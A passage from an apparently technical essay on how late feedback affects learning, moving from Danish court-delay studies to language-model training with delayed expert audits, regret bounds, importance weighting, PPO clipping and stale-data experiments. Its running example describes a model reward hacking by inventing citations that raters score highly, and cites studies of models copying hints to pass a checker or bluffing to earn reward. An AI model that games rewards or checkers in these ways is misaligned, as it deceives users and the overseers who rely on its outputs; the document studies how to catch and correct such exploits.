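The evidence from Denmark is better, but mixed. People sentenced to prison there often stay at home until they get a letter telling them to report. In 1994 the government decided that young men convicted of violence should go to prison straight after sentencing. Andersen's *First Imprisonment and the Age-Crime Curve* compared more than 500 young men sentenced before and after the change, all going to prison for the first time. Those who went in younger committed more crime afterwards. *Using a natural experiment to measure the impact of swifter punishment* (Andersen, 2020) likewise found that the faster process led to more reoffending.

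This result is weaker evidence against speed than it looks, because a man who goes to prison sooner is also younger when he enters and when he leaves. Prison may do more damage at 18 than at 19, and the man released earlier has more of his most crime-prone years ahead of him. Dušek and Traxler interpret the result as a mixture of ageing, time locked up and deterrence. It is therefore a poor test of whether a fast penalty deters, though it is a good reason to be careful about rushing teenagers into prison.

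In a later reform, in 2007, Denmark merged its 82 court districts into 24 and its 54 police districts into 12, which unintentionally created a backlog of cases. In *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism*, Andersen (2023) found that the average time from charge to verdict rose from about six months to as much as ten, and did not return to normal until 2011 or 2012. The delays affected cases of every kind, including those that ended in a fine or an acquittal.

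Five years after the charge, the same share of people had a new conviction whether their case had been slow or fast. But people with slow cases had more new convictions on average, because those who reoffended did so more often.

The delays built up gradually, so Andersen had to compare people charged in different years, and he acknowledges that other changes in those years could have affected the result. For many people with slow cases, the follow-up period also overlapped with the financial crisis, and the reform had reorganised the police who would catch them if they offended again. If the delay was responsible, the extra convictions after the verdict are consistent with association, with a signal of weakness, or with discounting by people who now expected slow courts. Andersen also suggests that months of uncertainty put people under stress.

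Andersen's most interesting finding is that, contrary to the lost-time theory, these people offended less while they waited, then offended more after the verdict, which made up the difference. Few of them were in custody, since Danish courts can detain people before trial only in fairly serious cases. Andersen thinks closer police attention may explain the restraint. People awaiting trial also have an obvious reason to behave.

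The Czech drivers had no such period of caution because they first learned they had been caught from the ticket, which was also the punishment. In Denmark, offenders learned of the charge months before the verdict. Lost time therefore seems to depend more on how soon offenders learn they have been caught than on how soon they are punished. A language model in training is closer to the Czech drivers, since sending an answer to an expert doesn't change the model until an update uses the expert's verdict.

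## What late feedback costs a learning algorithm

An expert's verdict may come back 50 updates late, but developers can store each answer under an ID and file the verdict under the same ID, so the penalty for an invented citation reaches the right answer however long the expert took. The delay doesn't shrink the penalty either, since calendar time by itself has no effect on training.

So two of the possible reasons why late punishments work less well on people, discounting and lost association, don't apply. The signal theory probably doesn't either, unless the model reasons about how closely its developers are checking. The remaining reason is lost time, as with the slow speeding tickets in Říčany. Lost time can do more harm here, because the quick scores keep rewarding the exploit and the model gets worse during the wait.

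### A trainer with a button

When a person trains a machine live, it becomes hard to match feedback to the right action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a small wheeled robot using a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot had made 6 to 24 more choices by the time the trainer pressed a button. If the system credited each press to the latest choice, it would usually reward or punish the wrong one.

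Their algorithm, COACH, corrects for this by crediting the press to the choice made six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier. It also gives some credit to earlier choices, with a weight that falls by 5 per cent per step, so a choice made 0.8 seconds before the press still gets about 40 per cent of the full weight. For the +4 button, the weight falls by only 0.01 per cent per step, which lets the trainer reward a long sequence of movements. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but MacGlashan and colleagues did not test COACH without the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

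They also found that people's feedback depends on what the learner has been doing recently. Volunteers trained a virtual dog, and in the last round it took the same mediocre route for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had only seen it behave badly until then rated its first step on that route +9.8 on average, while people who had already seen it take the mediocre route rated the same step −18.3.

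So a slow expert's verdict could go out of date even if it is correct. An expert might praise an answer as an improvement on last week's model when this week's model usually does better. The citation example avoids this problem because whether a study exists doesn't depend on how good the current model is.

### Regret in stable and adversarial worlds

Theorists measure the harm from delay as regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always making the best choice. With a penalty of 30, an invented citation earns 0.2 less on average than an honest answer, so a learner that invents 100 citations has a regret of 20.

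Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied a learner that chooses an option in every round and gets the feedback some rounds later, with a timestamp that identifies the choice. They found that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret in a stable world, where each option's reward varies randomly around a fixed average. Delay multiplies the regret in an adversarial world, where rewards can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the learner.

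For the stable case, they proved that

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × missing verdicts)

where the gap is how much worse an option is than the best one, and the missing verdicts are the most that can be outstanding for that option at once. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and a delay of 50 rounds, the added cost is at most 0.2 × 50 = 10. It stays at 10 whether the learner runs for a thousand rounds or a million.

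If an option's average reward never changes, a verdict on it from 50 rounds ago is as informative as a new one. The algorithm can therefore put late verdicts in a queue and feed them to an ordinary learning method as if they had just arrived. At worst, a 50-round delay makes the algorithm choose a bad option 50 more times.

In an adversarial world an old verdict may no longer be true. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. With a delay of 50 rounds there are 51 copies, and each gets its verdict before its next turn, so no copy experiences any delay. But each copy learns from only one round in 51. If an ordinary learner's regret grows as √n over n rounds, the total for the 51 copies is

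51 × √(n / 51) = √51 × √n

or about seven times as much as without delay. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret rises from 100 to about 714. The worst case is a world that stays the same for 51 rounds and then changes just as the first verdicts about it come in.

Later work made the adversarial result less severe. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give an algorithm whose regret there is of the order of

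√(K · T) + √D

where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and D the total delay, which is the sum of the delays of all the verdicts. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better. Delay now appears as an added term, but the term keeps growing. If every verdict is 50 rounds late, D is 50 × T, so over 10,000 rounds √D is about 707. With two options the other term is 141, and delay accounts for most of the regret. With 1,000 options it is 3,162, because the learner has so much to find out that delay matters less.

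The same algorithm also works in a stable world, and it doesn't need to be told in advance whether the world is stable. Delay there adds a loss of roughly the average gap times the number of missing verdicts, which also doesn't grow with time. Kuang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar pattern for tasks with many steps, where the expected delay adds a term that does not depend on how long training lasts.

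All these results are upper limits for algorithms designed to cope with delay. They don't guarantee anything about the methods developers use on language models.

### Is a policy that hunts for exploits an adversary?

In these theorems, the policy is the learner and the adversary is whatever sets the rewards. The policy's environment is stable as long as raters and experts keep the same standards. For example, an expert who would have rejected an invented citation 50 updates ago will still reject one today. Under these conditions, late verdicts on any one exploit should do only limited harm to learning.

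But the developers are also learning which answers to penalise, and their world does change. Suppose the policy finds a new exploit whenever they have dealt with the last one. Each exploit goes unpunished for a full audit lag, so the total loss from delay grows as long as training continues, much as it does in an adversarial world. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the policy doesn't deliberately switch exploits just as the verdicts arrive.

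Developers can also make the rewards unstable by retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In their tests on small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The rewards then change because of what the policy does, which is neither the stable case nor a deliberate attack.

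Some theory covers this middle ground. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, compare the learner with a best choice that moves over time. They cite an earlier bound of order √(d · T · (P + 1)), where d is the average delay and P is the total distance that the best choice moves. The same delay therefore raises the bound more when the best choice moves further. Developers are close to the stable case if their model has only a few exploits to find and nearer the adversarial case if it keeps finding new ones, but they can't learn from the theory which kind of model they have.

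### Fifty updates without a penalty

The regret bounds assume the learner gets no feedback on a choice until the verdict arrives, but in the citation example the raters immediately give wrong feedback.

A simple rule shows how much damage this could do. Suppose each update changes an exploit's log-odds by a learning rate of 0.25 times the exploit's gain in score. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the exploit's share of answers divided by the share of all other answers, so they are 0 at an even split and −4.6 at a share of 1 per cent. Raters score an invented citation 0.4 higher than an honest answer, so its log-odds rise by 0.1 per update. If it starts at 1 per cent of answers, its log-odds reach about 0.4 after 50 updates, which is a share of 60 per cent.

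The first verdicts arrive only then. If each batch has 1,000 answers and experts audit 20 of them, the 20 from the first batch contain 0.2 exploits on average, and there is more than an 80% chance that they contain none. Auditing 20 answers from the current batch would find 12 exploits. The developers therefore get almost entirely favourable verdicts while the model is inventing most of its citations.

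Now suppose the developers subtract 30 points for each exploit the experts find, and reweight the old verdicts to match how often the current policy gives each kind of answer. The exploit then scores 0.2 less than honesty on average, and its log-odds fall by 0.05 per update. The exploit takes 100 updates to fall back to 1 per cent, twice as long as the lag, because the penalty only just outweighs the extra reward from the raters. A penalty of 40 would halve that time.

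The total number of invented citations grows much faster than the lag:

| Audit lag (updates) | Peak share of exploits | Further updates to return to 1% | Exploits produced by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 20 | 500 |
| 25 | 11% | 50 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 60% | 100 | 27,000 |
| 100 | over 99% | 200 | 162,000 |

With no lag, the exploit would start to decline at once, and the model would produce only about 200 exploits before they died out. Doubling the lag from 25 to 50 updates makes the damage more than eight times as large. Once the exploit has taken over almost completely, it can't get more common, and each further update of lag adds about 3,000 exploits, 1,000 from the extra update of waiting and 2,000 from the two extra updates needed to undo it. The damage then grows in proportion to the lag, as in Joulani and colleagues' stable world.

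### How realistic is that growth?

A steady rise of 0.1 per update is probably too fast for a rare exploit. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that GRPO's average push on the log-odds is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the share of one of two kinds of answer. The model learns nothing about the choice between them from a group of answers that are all of one kind. At a share of 1 per cent, the push is only 4 per cent as strong as at 50 per cent.

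If the push followed that rule and peaked at 0.1, an exploit that started at 1 per cent would reach only 1.2 per cent in 50 updates and would need about 275 to reach 60 per cent, so the lag would hardly matter. But an exploit that started at 30 per cent would still reach 92 per cent in 50 updates, so a late audit is most dangerous when the exploit is already common. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores, which strengthens the push for rare answers. Bottman and Oblomkov left out that step, so the standard algorithm should fall between the two rules.

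Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. As wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the next update, which can make them more common still. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint.

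The researchers first trained the model on examples, 30 per cent of which were correct and 30 per cent exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Exploits displaced correct answers even though they earned no more reward, perhaps because copying was easier to learn. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 per cent of the test answers were correct. This audit rate is about 12 times the rate in the citation example, and the experiment had no audit lag.

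Under the simple rule a late penalty eventually undoes all the damage, but the outcome of real training may depend on what the model learned first. Bottman and Oblomkov asked a model whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. It could bluff by claiming that it did, which earned a reward without a proof, or give a refutation, which earned a reward only if a checker accepted it. When they trained one model with a low reward for refutations from the start, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and was at most 47 per cent after 160 steps. When they began with a high reward for refutations and then cut it to the same low level, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest. They didn't study delay, but leaving a penalty out of early training could plausibly do lasting harm in a similar way.

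Long gaps between expert checks are sometimes harmless. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes retraining the reward model at a fixed interval, such as every few hundred steps, and reports that this generally worked well across reasonable intervals. An exploit growing at 0.1 per update would take over completely within a few hundred steps, so any exploits there must have grown more slowly. The reward model had also learned from the expert's grades at the start, so it may never have rewarded an exploit as strongly as the raters in the citation example do. At each retraining, the expert, itself an AI model, graded new answers from the latest version of the model being trained.

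Delay can slow learning even when the feedback has no such bias. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared versions of RLHF that updated on simulated human choices after every batch of 64 prompts, after every 400 batches, or only at the end. They report that periodic updates beat a single update at the end, and that shorter intervals widened the gap. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the version that updated only at the end, which used 200,000. But the best method also selected the most informative pairs of answers to compare, so only part of that tenfold gain comes from using the feedback sooner.

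### Late corrections that go too far

Training can push invented citations to zero without harm, but other behaviour has a right amount. For example, a medical model should express doubt in some answers, and experts may correct it for doing so too rarely or too often. If their corrections arrive late, they will keep pushing the model in the same direction after it has reached the right amount.

Let x be the distance from the right amount. If each update removes a fraction a of the error as it stood τ updates earlier, then

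x(t+1) = x(t) − a · x(t−τ)

With no lag and a = 0.1, the error shrinks by 10 per cent per update and never changes sign. With a lag of 50, an error that starts at 1 reaches zero after 10 updates, but the verdicts arriving then are still about the original model, so every update keeps subtracting 0.1. After 51 updates the error is −4.1, and the next swing is even larger.

Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, worked out when such swings die away. They were studying networks trained on many computers at once, where some updates are based on an old copy of the network. If each update multiplies the error by a number z, the equation becomes

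z^(τ+1) − z^τ + a = 0

The error dies away if every solution for z, including the complex ones that represent swings, has a size below 1. This requires

0 < a < 2 · sin(π / (4τ + 2))

The upper limit on a safe correction is 2 with no lag, 1 with a lag of one update, 0.15 with a lag of 10 and about 0.031 with a lag of 50. For long lags, doubling the lag roughly halves the limit. At the limit, the swings neither grow nor fade, and a full swing takes 4τ + 2 updates, where τ is the lag. For a lag of 50, that is 202 updates.

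*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same condition. At a lag of 10, where the limit is 0.15, a correction of 0.2 made the error in their simulation grow without bound. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler and more cautious rule, which keeps *a* at or below 1/(2τ), or 0.01 for a lag of 50.

The relation also held in a real network. Giladi and colleagues trained an image classifier until it settled, then introduced a delay and raised the learning rate until the network left its solution. The highest learning rate at which the network stayed at its solution fell in inverse proportion to the delay. In their calculations, ordinary momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, lowered this limit further.

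Smaller corrections avoid the swings but make learning slower. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) shows that when the corrections are exact, learning continuously from delayed feedback is no better than taking one step and waiting for feedback on it before taking the next.

The error in the linear equation can grow forever, but a model can't express doubt in more than 100 per cent of its answers. GRPO's push also weakens as one kind of answer takes over, which the equation leaves out. An unstable model would therefore be more likely to swing between too much doubt and too little than to have an error that keeps growing.

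The equation also omits forces that act without delay, such as the usual term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose that term removes a fraction b of the model's distance from its starting point at every update. If b is larger than a but below 1, the swings die away however long the lag is, though the model settles somewhere between its starting point and the right amount. A constant preference among the raters would also change where the model settles, but not whether it settles.

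The hardest part of applying this is estimating a, which depends on both the learning rate and how strongly the behaviour responds to an update, so the learning rate of 0.25 in the citation example isn't enough to determine it. Developers could estimate a by giving the model some verdicts without delay and measuring how quickly its behaviour changes. They could also look for swings in the behaviour during training. If a full swing back and forth takes about four times the audit lag, late corrections are a likely cause.

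## Penalties for answers the model no longer gives

A late penalty can make a language model worse, even if the expert is right and the developers attach the verdict to the right answer. The formula for an update assumes that the answers in a batch come from the current policy, but an answer that waited 50 updates for an expert came from an older one. The penalty for that answer is therefore stale, and it can change the model by the wrong amount or change answers that nobody objected to.

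### Reweighting an old answer

An update should move the policy towards a higher average score on the answers it gives now. For one prompt, the direction is a sum over all possible answers y:

sum of π(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the answer's current probability and A(y) its advantage. Developers normally estimate this sum by drawing answers from the policy, so common answers turn up often and rare ones seldom. Answers from an older policy, π_old, turn up with the wrong frequencies. But multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(y) leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into an average over the old answers:

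sum of π_old(y) · (π(y) / π_old(y)) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The fraction in the middle is the importance weight. It gives the number of current answers that one old answer stands for.

Suppose 20 per cent of the old policy's answers to a prompt contained an invented citation, and 0.2 per cent of the current policy's answers do. Each such answer is weighted by its current probability divided by its old one, which is 0.002 / 0.20, or 0.01, so a penalty of 30 counts as 0.3. The old policy gave 200 of these answers in every 1,000. With the weight applied, they count as two, which is how many the current policy would give.

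If the exploit has spread from 1 per cent to 60 per cent over 50 updates, as in the earlier example, its weight is 60 and the penalty of 30 counts as 1,800. The late audit in that example found 0.2 exploits per batch on average, so the weighted penalties average 0.2 × 1,800 = 360 points. An audit of current answers would find 12 exploits and penalise each by 30 points, which also comes to 360.

Both audits lead to the same average penalty, but the penalty varies far more with the late audit. Usually the late audit finds no exploits and the developers subtract nothing, but when it does find one, they subtract at least 1,800 points at once. The standard deviation of the total penalty is about 800 points per batch, compared with 66 for an audit of current answers. Weighting also cannot help with an exploit that the old policy never produced, because no old answer contains it.

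### Five hundred small ratios

An answer's importance weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the ratio of each token's current probability to its old one. If each of 500 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. If each has become 1 per cent less likely, the weight is about 0.007. For a reasoning model's answer of 10,000 tokens, a rise of 0.1 per cent per token gives a weight of about 22,000.

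In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the spread of the product still grows with length. The ratios can differ from 1 even without any lag, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Stale but Stable*).

A common remedy is to truncate the weights. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, cap the weight of a penalised answer at 1, because one huge ratio on a bad answer can badly damage the model. They let the weight fall towards 0 as the answer gets rarer. Good answers keep their full weight however rare they become, so the model can still learn them quickly. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school maths problems, accuracy fell under uncorrected training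 as the data grew more off-policy. It stopped improving under PPO, a popular algorithm, but kept improving under their method.

Truncation suits the first citation example, where the weight of 0.01 is below the cap. In the second, it prevents a single very large correction by cutting the weight from 60 to 1, so the late penalties average 6 points per batch instead of 360. Meanwhile, the raters give the 600 exploits in each new batch a total of 240 points too many. With a cap of 1, the late penalties outweigh this excess only once the audited answers come from a policy that produced exploits at least two-thirds as often as the current one. Under the simple growth rule of the earlier example, this takes roughly another 50 updates, which about doubles the wait for an effective correction.

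### What PPO does with a late penalty

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is the algorithm on which GRPO builds. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to make several updates from one batch without changing the policy too much. For each token it maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the token's current probability divided by its old one, and ε is typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. With an advantage of −30, the objective works out as follows.

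| Ratio r | r · A | Clipped r · A | Smaller of the two | Strength of the push against the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.3 | −24 | −24 | None |
| 0.5 | −15 | −24 | −24 | None |
| 1 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| 3 | −90 | −36 | −90 | 90 |
| 60 | −1,800 | −36 | −1,800 | 1,800 |

In the first two rows the objective stays at −24 when r changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect. In the last two rows the minimum is the unclipped term, which falls without limit as r rises.

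Schulman and colleagues deliberately made this asymmetric, so that PPO ignores a change in r only when it would improve the objective. PPO stops penalising a token that has already become much rarer, but applies the full correction if the token has become more common, because the policy has then moved the wrong way. In their tests on seven simulated robots, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version without clipping averaged −0.39.

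PPO therefore loses very little when an exploit has become 100 times rarer, because the correctly weighted penalty was only 0.3. When an exploit has become 60 times more common, PPO's push against it is as large and as erratic as the importance weight would make it. Some developers add a second limit for this case. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), on training web-browsing agents, stops the objective from falling below c · A, where c is a constant above 1. If c is 3, the objective can't go below −90. But the objective is then constant for any ratio above 3, so the gradient there is zero, as *UP* (2026) sets out in its list of cases. A late penalty for an exploit that has become 60 times more common would then have no effect, whereas truncation would leave a push of 30.

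It is hard to say how often this would happen, because PPO computes a separate ratio for each token. If the sixtyfold rise were spread evenly over 500 tokens, each ratio would be about 1.008 and neither limit would matter. The rise is more likely to be concentrated in the few tokens where the answer turns towards a citation. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a penalty for an invented citation also falls on the harmless sentences around it. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that this leaves GRPO more exposed to the unlimited case than PPO, which estimates an advantage for each token.

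These protections work only if the developers save each token's probability when the policy produces it. In Pan's *Probe the Harness* (2026), the training software recomputed the "old" probabilities from the current model, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the clip never acted in any of the 21 runs that used it with stale data. If developers made the same mistake in an audit, every stale penalty would count in full, however rare the answer had become.

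### Pushing down an answer that is already rare

In on-policy training, a full penalty on a rare answer seldom causes trouble, because an answer that the policy seldom gives seldom appears in a batch. But a store of old answers keeps supplying it. Le Roux and colleagues show that the uncorrected objective can then improve without limit. Each halving of a bad answer's probability improves the objective equally, whether from 20 per cent to 10 or from two in a million to one, so training can keep lowering that probability indefinitely and eventually ruin the model.

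The damage spreads to other options because probabilities must add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes. A model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option, then converts the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. If the penalised option has probability π, a penalty step of size s lowers its logit by s · (1 − π) and raises every other option's logit by s times that option's own probability, so the most probable of the other options gets the biggest rise.

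The table shows one penalty step for a prompt with four possible answers, each treated as a single option. The step has a deliberately large size of 1 and penalizes an answer that the model now gives 0.2 per cent of the time. The last column shows the same step with an importance weight of 0.01.

| Answer | Before | After the full penalty | After the weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different invented citation | 60.0% | 68.0% | 60.1% |
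| Honest answer | 30.0% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| Refusal | 9.8% | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| Penalised citation | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

The penalised citation lost only 0.15 percentage points, but the other invented citation gained eight points. Nearly all of that gain came from the honest answer and the refusal, which nobody had penalised. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it gets worse as the penalised answer gets rarer. If the penalised citation had still made up 20 per cent of answers, with the others in about the same proportions as before, the step would have cut it to 7 per cent and left the honest answer at about 24 per cent, where it started. Squeezing would help if the honest answer were the most probable one, but late audits matter most when it isn't.

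Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The answers came from existing datasets, so the rejected ones were probably already unlikely under the model, as an abandoned exploit would be. During training, every kind of answer the researchers tracked became less probable, even the preferred ones, but the average log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after DPO.

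Their remedy was to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers first, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model beat the ordinary one in 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. Using this remedy in an audit of invented citations would mean teaching the model to invent them so that they could be penalised properly, which would be odd. Giving the stale penalty a small weight is simpler.

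However, the same experiments also give a reason to keep stale penalties. Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrasings of the answers that were not themselves used in training, and found that rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones. A penalty for an abandoned citation might likewise discourage similar citations that the model still gives, and a weight of 0.01 would discard most of that benefit. Importance weighting corrects for how often each answer occurs, but it ignores what the model could learn from one answer about another.

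It is also uncertain how strong squeezing is when penalties are a small part of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO also lowers the probability of answers, so the effect isn't confined to DPO. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) objects that a result from a single step may not hold over a whole training run, because rewards for good answers can change where the probability goes. In an audit, the quick scores would have this effect at every update.

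### Experiments with stale answers

Asynchronous training means generating answers and updating the model at the same time. In 2026 several groups tested how stale the data can get before this kind of training fails. Nearly all the tests used maths problems with answers that a program can check.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers it had generated 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates earlier. With no lag, training was stable. With a lag of 8, the model improved until about step 220, then its rewards and accuracy collapsed and did not recover. The collapse came at about step 150 with a lag of 16 and at about step 130 with a lag of 32.

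They noticed that successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions when the data was fresh, but in increasingly similar directions before a collapse. With a lag of 16, the similarity began rising around step 80, about 70 steps before the collapse. This resembles late corrections that keep pushing a model after it has reached the right amount. Their remedy, gradient alignment control, compares each update with the previous one. If the two are too similar, it shrinks the part they share, and if they are extremely similar, it skips the update.

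On the larger Qwen3-8B with a lag of 16, the remedy averaged 53.7 per cent on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 53.8 per cent for on-policy training and 48.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO on the same stale data. With a lag of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed, while training with the remedy stayed stable.

A lag of 32 doesn't always make training collapse, though. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate as well as the lag. They sent the current model to the answer-generating computers only every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so between refreshes the answers came from an increasingly outdated model. The table gives the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models.

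| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the refresh interval therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate, as it does in the linear model of delayed corrections. With 32 updates between refreshes and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or lower, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

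The two studies differ on timing. Xu and colleagues saw earlier collapses at longer lags, while in the table the lag doesn't affect when an unstable run fails. Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh and ran most settings once, so their times may look more regular than they are. They also found that the similarity between updates was a poor warning sign near the boundary. In one unstable setting, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the collapse.

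### Which stale answers do the damage?

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested a much longer gap of 1,024 updates between refreshes. Ordinary GRPO did not collapse, but it learned less, because as the policy moved away from the old answers, clipping stopped more and more tokens from contributing to the gradient. When the researchers widened the allowed range of ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

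They traced the collapse to below-average answers that the model had largely stopped giving. Suppose such an answer opens with a phrase that has become 10,000 times rarer and continues with words that follow naturally from it. The opening has a ratio of 0.0001, so GRPO barely penalises it. The later words have ratios near 1, because each ratio takes the preceding words as given. GRPO therefore penalises them at nearly full strength, although the current model would almost never reach them. The correct weight for each later word also multiplies in the ratios of all the earlier words, which makes it about 0.0001.

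To check this, Tian and colleagues removed different parts of the penalised answers from training. They prevented the collapse by removing the other tokens that came after the first tiny ratio, but not by removing only the tokens with tiny ratios. Their remedy discards a whole below-average answer if any of its tokens has become too rare, and keeps the wider range of ratios for everything else.

The next table compares the remedies from this study and from Xu and colleagues. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for a lag of 16 and over five for the longer lag. In the last two rows, "fresh" includes answers up to three updates old.

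| Model | Age of the answers | Ordinary GRPO | With the study's remedy | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 updates | 32.9% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 updates | 48.0% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Up to 1,023 updates | 41.8% | 48.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Up to 1,023 updates | 41.2% | 48.2% | 50.3% |

A model can evidently still learn from answers hundreds of updates old, as long as the developers drop penalties for text it has stopped producing. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) also suggests that a minority of tokens may cause much of the harm. Accuracy fell with all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, even though 80 to 95 per cent of tokens still passed the paper's on-policy test.

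Ordinary GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32 in one study but merely learned less at 1,024 in another. Different learning rates or software could explain the discrepancy. Pan's experiments show how much the software can matter. Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths with 96 updates between refreshes. Runs in which the clip never acted peaked at 73 to 74 per cent accuracy and ended between 10 and 28 per cent. Runs with importance weights for each token, truncated at 2, ended between 76 and 79 per cent.

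In a second set of experiments, Pan's importance-weighted runs at first collapsed to nearly zero reward because a queue error made the model train on its first batch 33 times in a row. Once each update used a new batch, the same method learned steadily. A published ranking of remedies may therefore reflect an error that doesn't show up in the usual logs.

The problem also occurs in larger models. Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a lag of 8, and its benchmark score peaked near 0.34 before falling to about 0.14, while a run with a lag of 1 stayed near 0.30. To fix this, they narrowed PPO's clip range for the tenth of tokens whose probabilities had changed most. With this change and a fix for differences in the model's internal routing, the model scored 34.8 per cent on a maths competition at a lag of 8 and 35.8 per cent at a lag of 1. They acknowledge that the ratio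 of a token's new probability to its old one is a crude guide to risk. A token whose probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 has a ratio of 100 but has gained only about a tenth of a percentage point.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to an audit queue. It separates the lag that builds up while the model is writing an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for training. The second kind keeps growing when answers arrive faster than training can use them. The paper's method discards surplus answers, starting with the stalest, but is more lenient with long answers that the model would still be likely to write. It matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47 per cent less computing time.

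A computer can easily replace discarded answers, but an expert's verdict may cost ten dollars or more. Developers could therefore apply the same test before the expert starts work, and replace any queued answer that the policy has stopped giving with one that it still gives.

### When only the verdict is late

In all these experiments, every answer in the batch comes from an older policy, and the model gets no fresh feedback. In an audit, only the expert's verdict is late. Raters still score current answers at every update, and the late penalties apply to at most 2 per cent of answers. An audit should therefore be safer than asynchronous training with the same lag, as long as no single penalty is too large.

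Most of the experiments used lags of 8 to 96 updates, but an expert who takes a week may be 1,000 updates late. If Song and colleagues' rule held at longer lags, a lag of 500 updates would require a learning rate about a sixteenth of the highest one that was stable at 32. That is probably too pessimistic for an audit, where most of the feedback is fresh, but none of these studies tested a mix of fresh and late feedback.

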